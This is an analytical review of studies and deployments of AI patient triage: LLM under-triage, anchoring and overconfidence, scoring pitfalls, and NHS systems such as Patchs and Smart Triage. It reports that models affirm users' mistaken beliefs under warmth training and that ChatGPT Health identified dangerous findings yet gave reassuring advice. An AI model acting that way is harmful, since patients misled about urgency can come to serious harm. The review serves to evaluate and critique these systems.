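A missing detail does less harm if the model detects the gap. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated 1,000 headache consultations with patients who communicated in different ways and disclosed different amounts. Sivanathan and colleagues report that, with a complete history, the models identified the correct diagnosis with 97.5% accuracy, and that those diagnoses included subarachnoid haemorrhages. When the history was only 20% complete, the share of cases in which a model detected that it could not yet decide rose from 5.2% to just 13.8%, so the models still committed to a diagnosis in about 86% of cases. The list of possible diagnoses did not get any longer.

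Some invented figures show why this matters for the escalation threshold. Consider the haemorrhage alone, and suppose that 1% of patients with a new headache have one. Suppose also that the pain peaked within seconds in 90% of those with a haemorrhage and 10% of the others. If the model asks and the patient says no, the odds of a haemorrhage fall from 1/99 to

(1/99) × (0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.0011,

which is a probability of about 0.11%. That is below the 0.5% threshold for a cost ratio of 200 to one. If the model never asks, the probability is still 1%, and the service should escalate the patient or ask the question. A model that treats silence as a "no" makes the risk look nine times smaller without having learned anything.

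More recent models' answers do sometimes include requests for information. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave written triage cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models could answer in prose, 37% of their 720 answers included at least one direct question to the patient. The rate ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. In 60% of the answers, the advice depended on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading that the patient was to take. These are keyword counts, so they do not measure the quality of the questions.

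### The weight of the first complaint

Asking patients questions helps only if the answers affect the decision. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested how models use the answers when a nurse has already asked the questions. They used 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations based on emergency department records and 50 written by two experienced emergency clinicians. Each case had a correct urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, assigned a level after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and again at four later points in the conversation.

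The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij proportional to (i − j)².

O_ij is the number of cases at true level *i* that the model put at level *j*, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the completed hospital record. Every model scored lower at every point in the conversation, and additional turns did not significantly improve the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower at the later points than after the first four turns. Turning on extended reasoning did not change this pattern.

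Srirag and colleagues deleted or moved parts of the conversation to find out which ones mattered. Deleting later turns made almost no difference to agreement. Deleting the four opening turns changed it by 0.02 to 0.21, and the change persisted to the end of the conversation. When the opening turns were moved to the end, agreement returned to normal as soon as the complaint appeared. The models seem to have relied on the complaint wherever it came, although the researchers call the effect anchoring, which usually means giving too much weight to whatever comes first. A woman who begins with "I've had a headache since yesterday" may therefore get the disposition for an ordinary headache, even if she later mentions the suitcase.

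In another experiment on 50 of the simulated conversations, models and three expert clinicians could choose when to commit to a level. Most models committed a quarter or halfway through the remaining turns, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. When they committed, every clinician scored at least 0.887. The best model, the larger of two Gemma models, scored 0.295, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215. The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to assign the right level.

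The models could also find much of that information. Even without the opening turns, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both identified the same 3.8 red flags on average in each of the most urgent simulated cases. The models failed to combine the evidence correctly. In the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct urgency level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six.

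The six models' answers clustered at levels 2 and 3, so they rated some of the most urgent patients too low and some of the least urgent too high. Their answers also agreed more with each other than with the correct levels, which means a second model used to check the first would often repeat its mistakes.

The simulated conversations had roughly equal numbers of patients at each urgency level, unlike real queues, and all concerned emergency departments. The gap may be larger or smaller in general practice, where fewer patients are seriously ill.

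### Reassurance from other people

Patients often repeat what other people have told them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" changes the advice given by ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. The researchers tested it within days of its launch.

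The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one with objective findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians independently assigned each of the 60 vignettes (short written cases) to one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Thirty vignettes had a single correct level, and the other 30, the edge cases, had two acceptable neighbouring levels.

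Each vignette had 16 variants, which combined two races and two sexes, with or without an anchoring remark and with or without an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, though the study was too small to rule out an important one.

In edge cases, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without an anchoring remark and in 32 of 240 with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The abstract attributes the effect to family or friends who minimised the symptoms, but according to the methods, some of the remarks were false alarms, and the odds ratio counts shifts in both directions. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less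 urgent care. Of the 32 that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted.

The remarks had no significant effect in the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours. The system under-triaged these cases in 17.9% of responses without a remark and 13.4% with one, according to the supplementary tables by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The test therefore gives good evidence that such remarks affect close decisions, but little evidence that they cause dangerous decisions.

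Other models may be more susceptible to anchoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of each of two emergency vignettes from this test on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 variants for asthma and 9 of 16 for a complication of diabetes, and its answers varied most when the vignette included an anchoring remark.

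Sivanathan and colleagues describe two related weaknesses, one of which is that language models tend to accept false information. When researchers inserted an invented laboratory value, sign or diagnosis into a case, models built on it 50% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and on what the researchers did to prevent it. On the 10,932 items of *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when a plausible falsehood was added.

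The other weakness is that models tend to agree with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that warmer models made more errors and were more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user was distressed. Patients often attribute their symptoms to something harmless, such as stress, and a model trained to be warm may accept that explanation. Neither group measured triage decisions, so the effect on missed emergencies is unknown.

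### Confidence that does not fall

A service could tolerate many of these errors if the model stated lower confidence when it made them, because the service could then send low-confidence cases to a clinician. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* suggests that stated confidence is of little use for choosing which cases to send.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected 1,665 confidence ratings, and 95.6% were "high". The chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, each time with high confidence. If clinicians had reviewed only the answers with lower confidence, they would have checked about 73 and caught none of these 23 errors. The messages were meant to contain every clinical fact needed to choose the right level, so missing information is unlikely to explain the overconfidence. AMIE's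 confidence did not predict its accuracy in the Boston clinic either.

As Sivanathan and colleagues point out, triage requires confidence that the model has sufficiently excluded the dangerous alternatives to the leading diagnosis. Even well-founded confidence in the leading diagnosis itself would not be enough to clear a patient.

Models do not make good use of the chances a conversation gives them to reconsider. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a benchmark on which leading models revised their judgements less well than senior physicians as new information arrived. The models were overconfident and rarely answered that a new fact made no difference. In other research, models tended to stick to an answer once they had given it, and to overcorrect when someone challenged them. If a filter behaves the same way, a patient who objects to being sent home may get a different decision from one with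 identical symptoms who accepts it.

### Advice milder than the explanation

The emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test show a model identifying a danger and then advising the patient to wait. The table gives the results for the 30 clear vignettes.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Too mild | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
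| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The body of the paper and its supplementary tables show that the system correctly triaged 35% of patients who could stay at home and 48% of emergencies. The error rates were therefore 64.8% and 51.6%. Reports disagree about what 35% and 48% mean, and epocrates' *ChatGPT under‑triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) presents them as error rates. The paper's abstract is easy to misread this way because it puts both numbers next to the word "failures".

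The system sent none of the patients in the 64.8% to an emergency department, and most of the errors were by one level, to a scheduled appointment. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) incorrectly describes these patients as people wrongly told to seek immediate care.

The 51.6% represents 33 errors in 64 responses, which covered only two conditions: a worsening asthma attack in a 36-year-old, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, in a 23-year-old. Asthma accounts for 28 of the errors. In all 33, the system recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

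In one asthma response, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but added that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In ketoacidosis, it correctly named an early or mild form of the condition, but Ramaswamy and colleagues regard any ketoacidosis as an emergency. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, also reports that the explanations often identified dangerous findings while the advice reassured the patient.

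More information sometimes made the advice worse. The system sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all 16 variants when it had only symptoms, but in 11 when it also had laboratory results. The other five responses cited reassuring details, such as normal potassium or the patient's ability to sip fluids. None of these details ruled out the diagnosis that the laboratory results supported. This difference comes from a single patient's case, but it resembles the effect of a friend's reassurance.

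Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested textbook cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). The system under-triaged none of these cases in 128 responses. The researchers suggest that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the urgency depends on how the illness is likely to develop. When the physicians had accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 48 hours, the system chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. It also displayed a suicide crisis message inconsistently, which is a separate safeguard.

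### OpenAI's reply and the retests

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and is misleading about real performance. The company also argued, according to Medical Economics, that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test prompt instructed the system to reply with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question.

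Some referees of the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues had raised similar points before publication. One found the prompts unlike anything a real patient would write and suggested letting the system answer freely. The same referee noted that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests if the variants hardly affected the output. With the textbook emergencies included, the under-triage rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to write.

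Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the system is unlikely to do better with incomplete messages from real people than with tidy ones. The trial by Bean and colleagues gives this some support. But a conversation also lets the model ask for missing information, and neither side has tested ChatGPT Health that way.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues retested the 60 vignettes on six newer models, but not on ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. They kept the clinical facts the same and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. A physician checked the rewritten messages, and two language models converted the prose answers to the four levels. The table gives the share of answers that under-triaged the same four emergency vignettes.

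| Message | Form of answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Prose | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Prose | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording | Letter only | 20.8% |

The judges read every prose answer that counted as a miss as recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a further condition was met. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, a typical answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or couldn't be checked. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

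An earlier version of the paper claimed that triage failures came from the evaluation format rather than model capability, citing, among other evidence, an asthma case where three models did badly when they had to choose a lettered answer but perfectly when they answered in prose. A fuller retest gave results in the opposite direction, and the revised paper withdraws the general claim. It concludes that measured accuracy depends on format, and acknowledges that the study design cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges score it.

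A conditional answer may be good advice from a chatbot that people use at home. But a patient filter usually has to put the patient in a queue, so it can't leave the condition open unless someone checks whether it was met. The letter formats are closer to what a filter does. In those formats, the newer models under-triaged emergencies in about one in five answers, and every miss was on the asthma case without objective findings.

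Physicians disagree about whether that case is an emergency. Three agreed that it was, citing clinical guidelines. The physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that either asthma vignette was an emergency. If that physician is right, ketoacidosis is the only undisputed emergency in the original test, and the rate for ChatGPT Health falls to 5 of 32, or 16%.

The newer models performed only slightly better than ChatGPT Health on this test. Across all 60 vignettes, they gave an acceptable level in 81.8% of answers with the original prompt, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions.

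### How scoring hides delay

ChatGPT Health rated every emergency it missed one level too low. A scoring system that counts any prompt referral as safe would record no misses. *IyawoBench v2.0* shows how large this effect can be. Each of its 200 synthetic fever cases has one of three dispositions: refer now, refer today or treat here. Half are emergencies that need referral now.

The benchmark's first version measured lenient sensitivity, the share of emergencies that a model did not assign to "treat here". All three models scored 100%. The second version added strict sensitivity, the share that a model assigned to "refer now". Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B still scored 100%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 23% because it downgraded 77 of the 100 emergencies from "now" to "today". These included cases of sepsis, meningitis or severe malaria, in which a delay of hours can matter.

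The benchmark's balanced weighting charges 8 units for each of these downgrades and 20 for an emergency that the model keeps at the health centre. The 77 downgrades alone therefore cost

77 × 8 / 200 = 3.08 units per patient.

The best model's total penalty for all its errors was 1.86. The benchmark comes from Iyawo Health, which runs a triage platform. Some of the failure labels in the benchmark's summary table contradict its definitions, so the counts are more informative than the labels.

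Strict sensitivity covers only the top level of urgency, so it misses under-triage at the levels below. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on this measure, but of the 60 patients who needed same-day referral, it assigned 21 to treatment at the health centre. To detect such errors, a service has to measure under-triage separately at every level and record how many levels too low each under-triaged patient was placed.

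The psychiatric triage study scores the four levels from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct score from the chatbot's, so a negative result means under-triage. The average can mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one emergency patient is told to stay at home (−3) and three healthy patients are each sent one level too high (+1 each), the average error is zero. The study avoids this problem by also reporting absolute errors and separate rates of under-triage and over-triage for each level.

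In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested language models on 300 messages that patients sent to an online medical service, and reported under-triage and severe under-triage separately. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.475 out of 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to each of the four triage levels. When two models agreed on self-care, they were usually right, but their agreement on an urgent review was unreliable. Zhou and Li conclude that such models can help prioritise messages and select cases for human review, but should not decide alone. Only 26 of the 300 messages were emergencies, too few for a precise estimate of how often a model misses one.

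Even a graded score depends on how its levels divide up time. The scale in the ChatGPT Health test has no level between "go to the emergency department now" and "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Advice to be seen within a few hours therefore scores the same as advice to wait two days, although the two are very different for someone having an asthma attack. A service assessing how much harm under-triage could do should also record the delay in hours.

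### Does a structured interview help?

Simply telling a model to ask for missing information can make its diagnoses less accurate. Sivanathan and colleagues cite *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 13,917 people. Some talked to an AI agent that completed a structured set of questions about symptoms before it committed to a diagnosis, while others directed the conversation themselves. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the structured interviews led to better diagnoses. The resulting lists of diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same dialogue, though the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

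This is the best evidence that the second fault, the failure to ask, can be corrected without a new model. But the study measured diagnostic accuracy on everyday illness, and a filter's safety depends on rare emergencies. If one in a thousand of the nearly 14,000 participants had an emergency, there would be about 14 emergencies in the whole study, and the average accuracy would hardly change if the agents missed all of them.

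A system may also stop asking questions too early if it judges each one by whether its answer alone could move the patient across the escalation threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5%, the patient's risk is 0.2%, and a "yes" to either of two independent questions would double the odds. One "yes" would raise the risk to only about 0.4%, so the system would ask neither question. Two would raise it to about 0.8%, and the patient should be escalated. A fixed interview avoids this by asking both, but makes the conversation longer for everyone.

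A better interview cannot correct a model that does not use the answers when judging urgency. In the study by Srirag and colleagues, the models still relied on the presenting complaint even though a nurse had already asked the questions. ChatGPT Health had the asthma patient's blood gas result and identified the danger in it, but still underestimated the urgency. Correcting these failures requires changing how the model turns findings into a disposition.

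Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried a modest version of this by telling models to reason as a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient must be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant then chose an acceptable level in 90.0% of cases, compared with 74.2% for the same messages without the instruction. This was a single run, and it measured accuracy at all levels, not missed emergencies. Extra reasoning did not clearly help, since both Claude models did slightly worse with extended thinking.

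A proper test of either remedy would have to hide information from the model. Sivanathan and colleagues propose simulated patients who withhold details in a controlled way, with evaluators who know the diagnosis and the correct disposition. The score would measure diagnostic accuracy, under-triage of dangerous conditions and needless escalation. Sivanathan and colleagues would also require evidence that rare presentations are as common among the simulated patients as in real populations, and that good results in simulation predict good results with real patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefer to script the patient's answers in advance, which avoids the need for a second language model to play the patient. However, a script contains answers only to the questions its writer foresaw, so it may have no reply to an unusual question that would have revealed the emergency.

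## Automated triage of requests to general practices

General practices in England already use automated triage on real patients. The two best-documented systems are Patchs, which uses a trained classifier to assess urgency, and Smart Triage, which uses fixed rules. Tests of ChatGPT Health and similar chatbots therefore reveal little about either. In July 2026 the NHS announced a third system, for its own app. The three differ most in what can happen to a request before anyone at the practice reads it.

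### Urgent requests in a long inbox

Patients who ring a practice wait in a queue and then talk to a receptionist, but they can send an online form at any hour without doing either. *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024), the protocol for a trial of Patchs, describes an inbox that shows the oldest request first and that staff read one form at a time. If 120 forms arrive before 8 am and a receptionist spends three minutes on each, she reaches the last one at about 2 pm, even if it describes a heart attack.

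The protocol includes an analysis of 122,504 requests to 80 practices. Staff had marked 7,922 of them (6.5%) as urgent or as emergencies, meaning that the patient could come to harm unless the practice dealt with the request within 48 or 24 hours respectively. On average, practices missed those limits for 25% of these requests, or roughly one in 60 of all requests. The time is measured until staff mark a request as complete, so some of the delay may be in paperwork rather than care. But delays in care can be serious. Brown and colleagues cite a study of over 300,000 urinary tract infections in elderly patients, in which 13.4% were treated late and late treatment was associated with a higher chance of hospital admission and sepsis.

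Staff also misjudge requests, but it is hard to establish how often because studies of these systems usually treat the staff's decision as correct. Telephone triage gives some indication. NHS 111 chose one of its two milder dispositions for about a quarter of the callers with suspected COVID-19 who later died or needed organ support. Nurses using identical software differed widely in how often they chose an urgent outcome. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* compared physicians with software directly, using 51 written cases chosen to resemble a British GP's on-call day. Ada, one of the symptom checkers, correctly triaged 13 of the 14 emergencies, which was not significantly different from the physicians' result. However, 14 emergencies were too few to detect anything but a large difference.

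An imperfect filter could therefore still be an improvement if it misses fewer emergencies than staff do or gets the others seen sooner. Shaw and colleagues note that more research is needed to compare errors in AI and human triage.

### Patchs and the order of the queue

About 1,000 English practices used Patchs in 2024, and about 200 of them had switched on its AI triage. The patient answers open questions about the problem in free text. A deep-learning model uses this text, the type of request and the patient's age and sex to classify the request as emergency, urgent or routine. Emergencies get a red flag and go to the top of the inbox, followed by urgent requests with an orange flag. The software also fills in the staff's triage decision in advance, but staff can change it.

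Spectra Analytics, which created Patchs, developed the model on 43,998 requests to 52 practices and held back a tenth of them for testing. The correct answer was the urgency that staff had assigned. According to Brown and colleagues, the model caught 84% of the urgent and emergency requests in the test data, and 94% in a later evaluation on 19,805 new requests at 14 practices. If staff at those 14 practices saw the model's flag before they recorded their own decision, the 94% partly measures how often they didn't change it. Neither figure accounts for false alarms. Brown, who leads the trial, is also the company's part-time chief medical officer and a shareholder. His co-investigators have no conflict of interest.

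A sensitivity of 84% could be a considerable gain in a system that only reorders the inbox, though it would be alarming in one that turned away every patient it did not flag. With reordering, 84 of every 100 urgent patients move to the top, while the other 16 wait about as long as before, plus the time that staff spend on false alarms ahead of them. This holds only if staff read the unflagged requests as carefully as they used to, and a receptionist who has found the flags reliable may start to skim the rest.

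Patchs also sends patients advice based on the urgency its model predicts. If the model predicts an emergency, Patchs immediately advises the patient to contact the emergency services. If it predicts an urgent problem and the practice is closed, Patchs advises the patient to contact NHS 111. If it predicts a routine problem, Patchs may show the patient self-help advice from the NHS website. A patient who accepts the advice can cancel the request, which then goes into a separate folder that staff can choose to open.

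If the model classified the woman with the headache as routine and she accepted advice about headaches, she would become a diverted patient, and nobody at the practice would have to look at her form. OneAdvanced, which now sells Patchs, advertises a clinical review of every request, but cancelled requests would be an exception unless the company has changed the process since 2024.

Practices can also use the model to turn urgent requests away. OneAdvanced's *The future of GP access* describes a rule that blocks urgent online requests after a chosen time, such as 2 pm. The AI reads each request, asks the patient for more information if necessary, and rejects any it classifies as urgent. This is meant to keep urgent problems out of the inbox once the practice has no capacity left that day. But a patient whose request is correctly classified as urgent then has to get help some other way, while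 a patient whose urgency the model underestimates joins the queue.

### Smart Triage and automatic booking

Rapid Health's Smart Triage triages requests and books appointments. Patients describe their symptoms online, by phone or at the desk, and answer structured questions. The software uses this information to determine how urgent the problem is and what kind of care it needs. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, a programme that helps new products spread through the health service, says Smart Triage is the only fully autonomous system of its kind in the UK and works without intervention from staff or clinicians.

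Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026) describes the assessment as pre-defined clinical logic that the company maintains. It also mentions "AI-enabled components" without specifying what they do. A practice can choose which local service or type of appointment each outcome leads to, but it cannot change the assessment. If its GPs think the rules give a symptom too little urgency, they can assign the resulting outcome an earlier appointment or ask the company to change the logic. With fixed rules, the company can at least trace an error to the question or branch that produced it.

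According to Rapid Health's *Better manage patient demand with smarter triage in primary care*, the system triages every medical request before it reaches the practice. A clinician can therefore disagree only after the patient has a disposition, and often only after the appointment is booked. This autonomous use is no longer confined to a few sites. Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026) reported in April that more than a million patients could book through Smart Triage in the app. Shaw and colleagues' statement that people still review the final decisions in NHS triage does not fit this system well.

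Patients who need an appointment see an average of 61 slots and typically choose one three to seven days ahead, according to the NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*. This is convenient for patients whose problems can wait, but if the triage rules have underestimated a patient's urgency, letting them choose any slot could delay their care by days.

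The published results concern access. iatroX's *Autonomous AI Triage in the NHS* reports that at one practice, The Groves Medical Centre, the system allocated 91% of appointments without staff and waiting times fell by 73%. Shorter waits benefit ill patients, but neither figure shows how many patients needed care sooner than the system offered it. Wrongly sending more people to a pharmacy would also shorten the wait for everyone else.

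### The NHS App tool

The new tool, which Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* calls "My NHS GP", asks patients in the NHS App about their problem. It adapts its follow-up questions to the answers, may request photos, and then writes a summary to help clinicians diagnose and prioritise the case. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) reports that a clinician reviews the case and the patient hears about the next step by phone or text message. The next step may be, for example, a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care. The NHS plans to offer the tool to more than 200,000 patients in London within a year and to all users of the app by April 2028.

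UKNIP reports that clinicians review all of the AI's advice during the trial and can override it. What will happen after the trial is less clear. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes a tool that either directs patients to a service or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities, so some patients could be directed to a service without a clinician reviewing the decision. Clow and Hope (2026) write in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* that the app's triage will include clinical review. Their example is a fictional 39-year-old man who has had a cough for four weeks. Within a few minutes, he answers questions in the app, which refers him for tests and lets him book them, and no clinician appears in the example. The tool will be autonomous if clinicians end up reviewing only a sample of cases afterwards.

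The pilot took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients at four sites. The main result is a 29% reduction in the number of people queuing on the phone. In a steady queue, the average number of people waiting equals the rate at which they join multiplied by their average wait. A fall of 29% could therefore mean 29% fewer callers, the same number of callers with 29% shorter waits, or a drop of about 16% in both. In LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, James Murray, the health secretary, claimed instead that the pilot had reduced the volume of calls in the morning rush by about a third.

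Pulse points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether they had only switched from the telephone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall. NHS England's announcement also gives no figure for under-triage. The pilot may have been safe, but a shorter phone queue does not show that patients were triaged safely.

The announcement also does not name the supplier or the type of model. The tool may well use a language model, since it adapts its questions and writes summaries, but rules and templates can do both. The table compares the tool with the other systems, as their developers or researchers have described them.

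| System | How it judges urgency | What can happen before staff see the request |
|---|---|---|
| NHS 111 online | Fixed question tree | The patient gets a disposition |
| Smart Triage | Pre-defined clinical logic, plus unspecified AI components | The patient gets a disposition and can book |
| Patchs | Deep-learning classifier | The request moves up the inbox, or the patient accepts advice and cancels |
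| NHS App tool | Not stated in the announcement | During the trial, clinicians review all advice |

Other products are harder to classify. GP Triage (2026), for example, describes an AI module that asks adaptive questions and works "in a probabilistic fashion". The health service itself depends on suppliers for much of its information about these products. NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), a report on the South East of England, is based mainly on a survey of 46 suppliers. Of these, 60% responded, and their answers covered 32 AI products.

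Language models are getting closer to use in Patchs. OneAdvanced and the chip company NVIDIA have tested a model called Care Navigator LLM, trained on requests from Patchs patients. OneAdvanced reports that it was twice as accurate as a control group of GPs on 1,235 requests outside its training data. The Next Web (2026) describes this as a narrow test of whether the model can detect the clinical topic. The topic determines which follow-up questions the patient gets, but it doesn't show how urgent the request is. "Headache" would be the correct topic for both the woman with the haemorrhage and thousands of people with tension headaches.

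The model can also learn from GPs' corrections, according to TelcoNews UK's *OneAdvanced & NVIDIA test sovereign AI for NHS triage* (2026). But GPs can correct only the cases they see. If the system helps to divert patients away from GPs, it will get no corrections when it wrongly diverts someone, which is the most important kind of error, unless someone follows up those patients.

### Agreement with GPs on 649 requests

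Alamoudi and colleagues identified a lack of tests on real patients in primary care, which a 2025 preprint, *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*, partly addresses. It compared the AI product Visiba Triage with GPs on requests for same-day appointments from 649 people in the UK between January and June 2024. The AI and the GPs chose the same one of eight urgency levels for 83.7% of them. Where they differed, the AI was more likely to be too cautious than not cautious enough. None of the patients the AI rated non-urgent were emergencies in the GPs' judgement, and the paper reports no significant under-triage.

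How reassuring that is depends on how many of the 649 patients were emergencies, which the abstract does not report. As with the zero stops in the Boston clinic, finding no such errors only sets an upper 95% confidence limit on the share of emergencies that the AI would rate as non-urgent. If 1% of the patients were emergencies, there were about 6 of them and the limit is 39%. If 6.5% were, matching the share of Patchs requests that staff rated urgent or worse, there were about 42 and the limit is 7%. People who ask for a same-day appointment may be sicker than average, so 6.5% could be closer to the truth, but even then the AI could be rating one emergency in fifteen as non-urgent.

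The result for non-urgent patients also doesn't cover smaller errors, such as rating an emergency as only urgent, which could cause a dangerous delay. And because the GPs' ratings were the standard, if both the AI and the GP underestimated a patient's urgency, the study would count that as agreement. The study is reasonable evidence that the product usually makes the same choice as a GP, but weak evidence about rare emergencies.

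The GPs the researchers interviewed were confident in the AI at the two ends of the scale, self-care and emergencies, but saw its poor integration with medical records as a limitation. The 2024 Patchs model does not use the record either. A patient with a headache who takes blood thinners is at greater risk of a bleed, but without the record, the software has that information only if the patient mentions the medicine.

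### The Manchester and Oxford studies

The University of Manchester's trial of Patchs tests whether AI triage helps staff deal with urgent patients sooner. The researchers planned to recruit at least 40 practices that used Patchs without the AI, and to randomly assign half of them to switch it on for 12 months. The other practices carry on as before, and the company does not contact them about the AI until the trial ends, because disappointed customers might stop using Patchs. The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that staff complete late, and the target is at least 2,928 such requests. The trial's public registry entry, University of Manchester's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), gives April 2026 as the completion date and lists no results.

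This is a much better design than a before-and-after comparison at one practice, but its main outcome defines urgent requests differently in the two groups. In the control practices, a request counts as urgent only if staff mark it so. In the AI practices, it also counts if the AI flags it and staff leave the flag in place. Suppose each group has 100 truly urgent requests and completes 25 of them late, a rate of 25%. If the AI also flags 50 routine requests, which staff see at the top of the inbox and complete on time, the rate in the AI group falls to 25 out of 150, or 17%, although no ill patient has received care sooner. The researchers plan a further analysis that applies the AI's labels in both groups, which should reveal such an effect.

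A second weakness is that Brown and colleagues assume patients who cancel a request after a message directs them elsewhere have sought care from another service without delay. They will repeat the analysis without these patients, but neither analysis will show what happened to them. The trial also counts emergency department visits and emergency admissions for each practice. These totals could reveal a large problem, but a few missed emergencies would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

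The University of Manchester's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* describes a second study, with an estimated 226,821 patients over four years. The researchers will build new versions of the Patchs models using four methods, including a language model, and compare them across regions, over time and between groups of patients. They will then run the best versions in the background at practices that do not use the AI, so that staff make their decisions without seeing the predictions or being influenced by them. After that, they will introduce these versions at practices that do use the AI.

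The study's main outcome is less suitable for safety. According to Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the registry entry, it is the F1 score of each model, which combines precision (the share of flagged requests that are truly urgent) with sensitivity. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A missed emergency and a false alarm therefore lower the score equally. The filter in the earlier example of 10,000 requests caught 95 of 100 emergencies, raised 1,980 false alarms and had an F1 score of 0.09. A filter that caught 50 of the emergencies and raised 50 false alarms would score 0.50. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the second filter does more than three times as much harm as the first. A practice choosing between models would need to see each model's sensitivity and false alarm rate separately.

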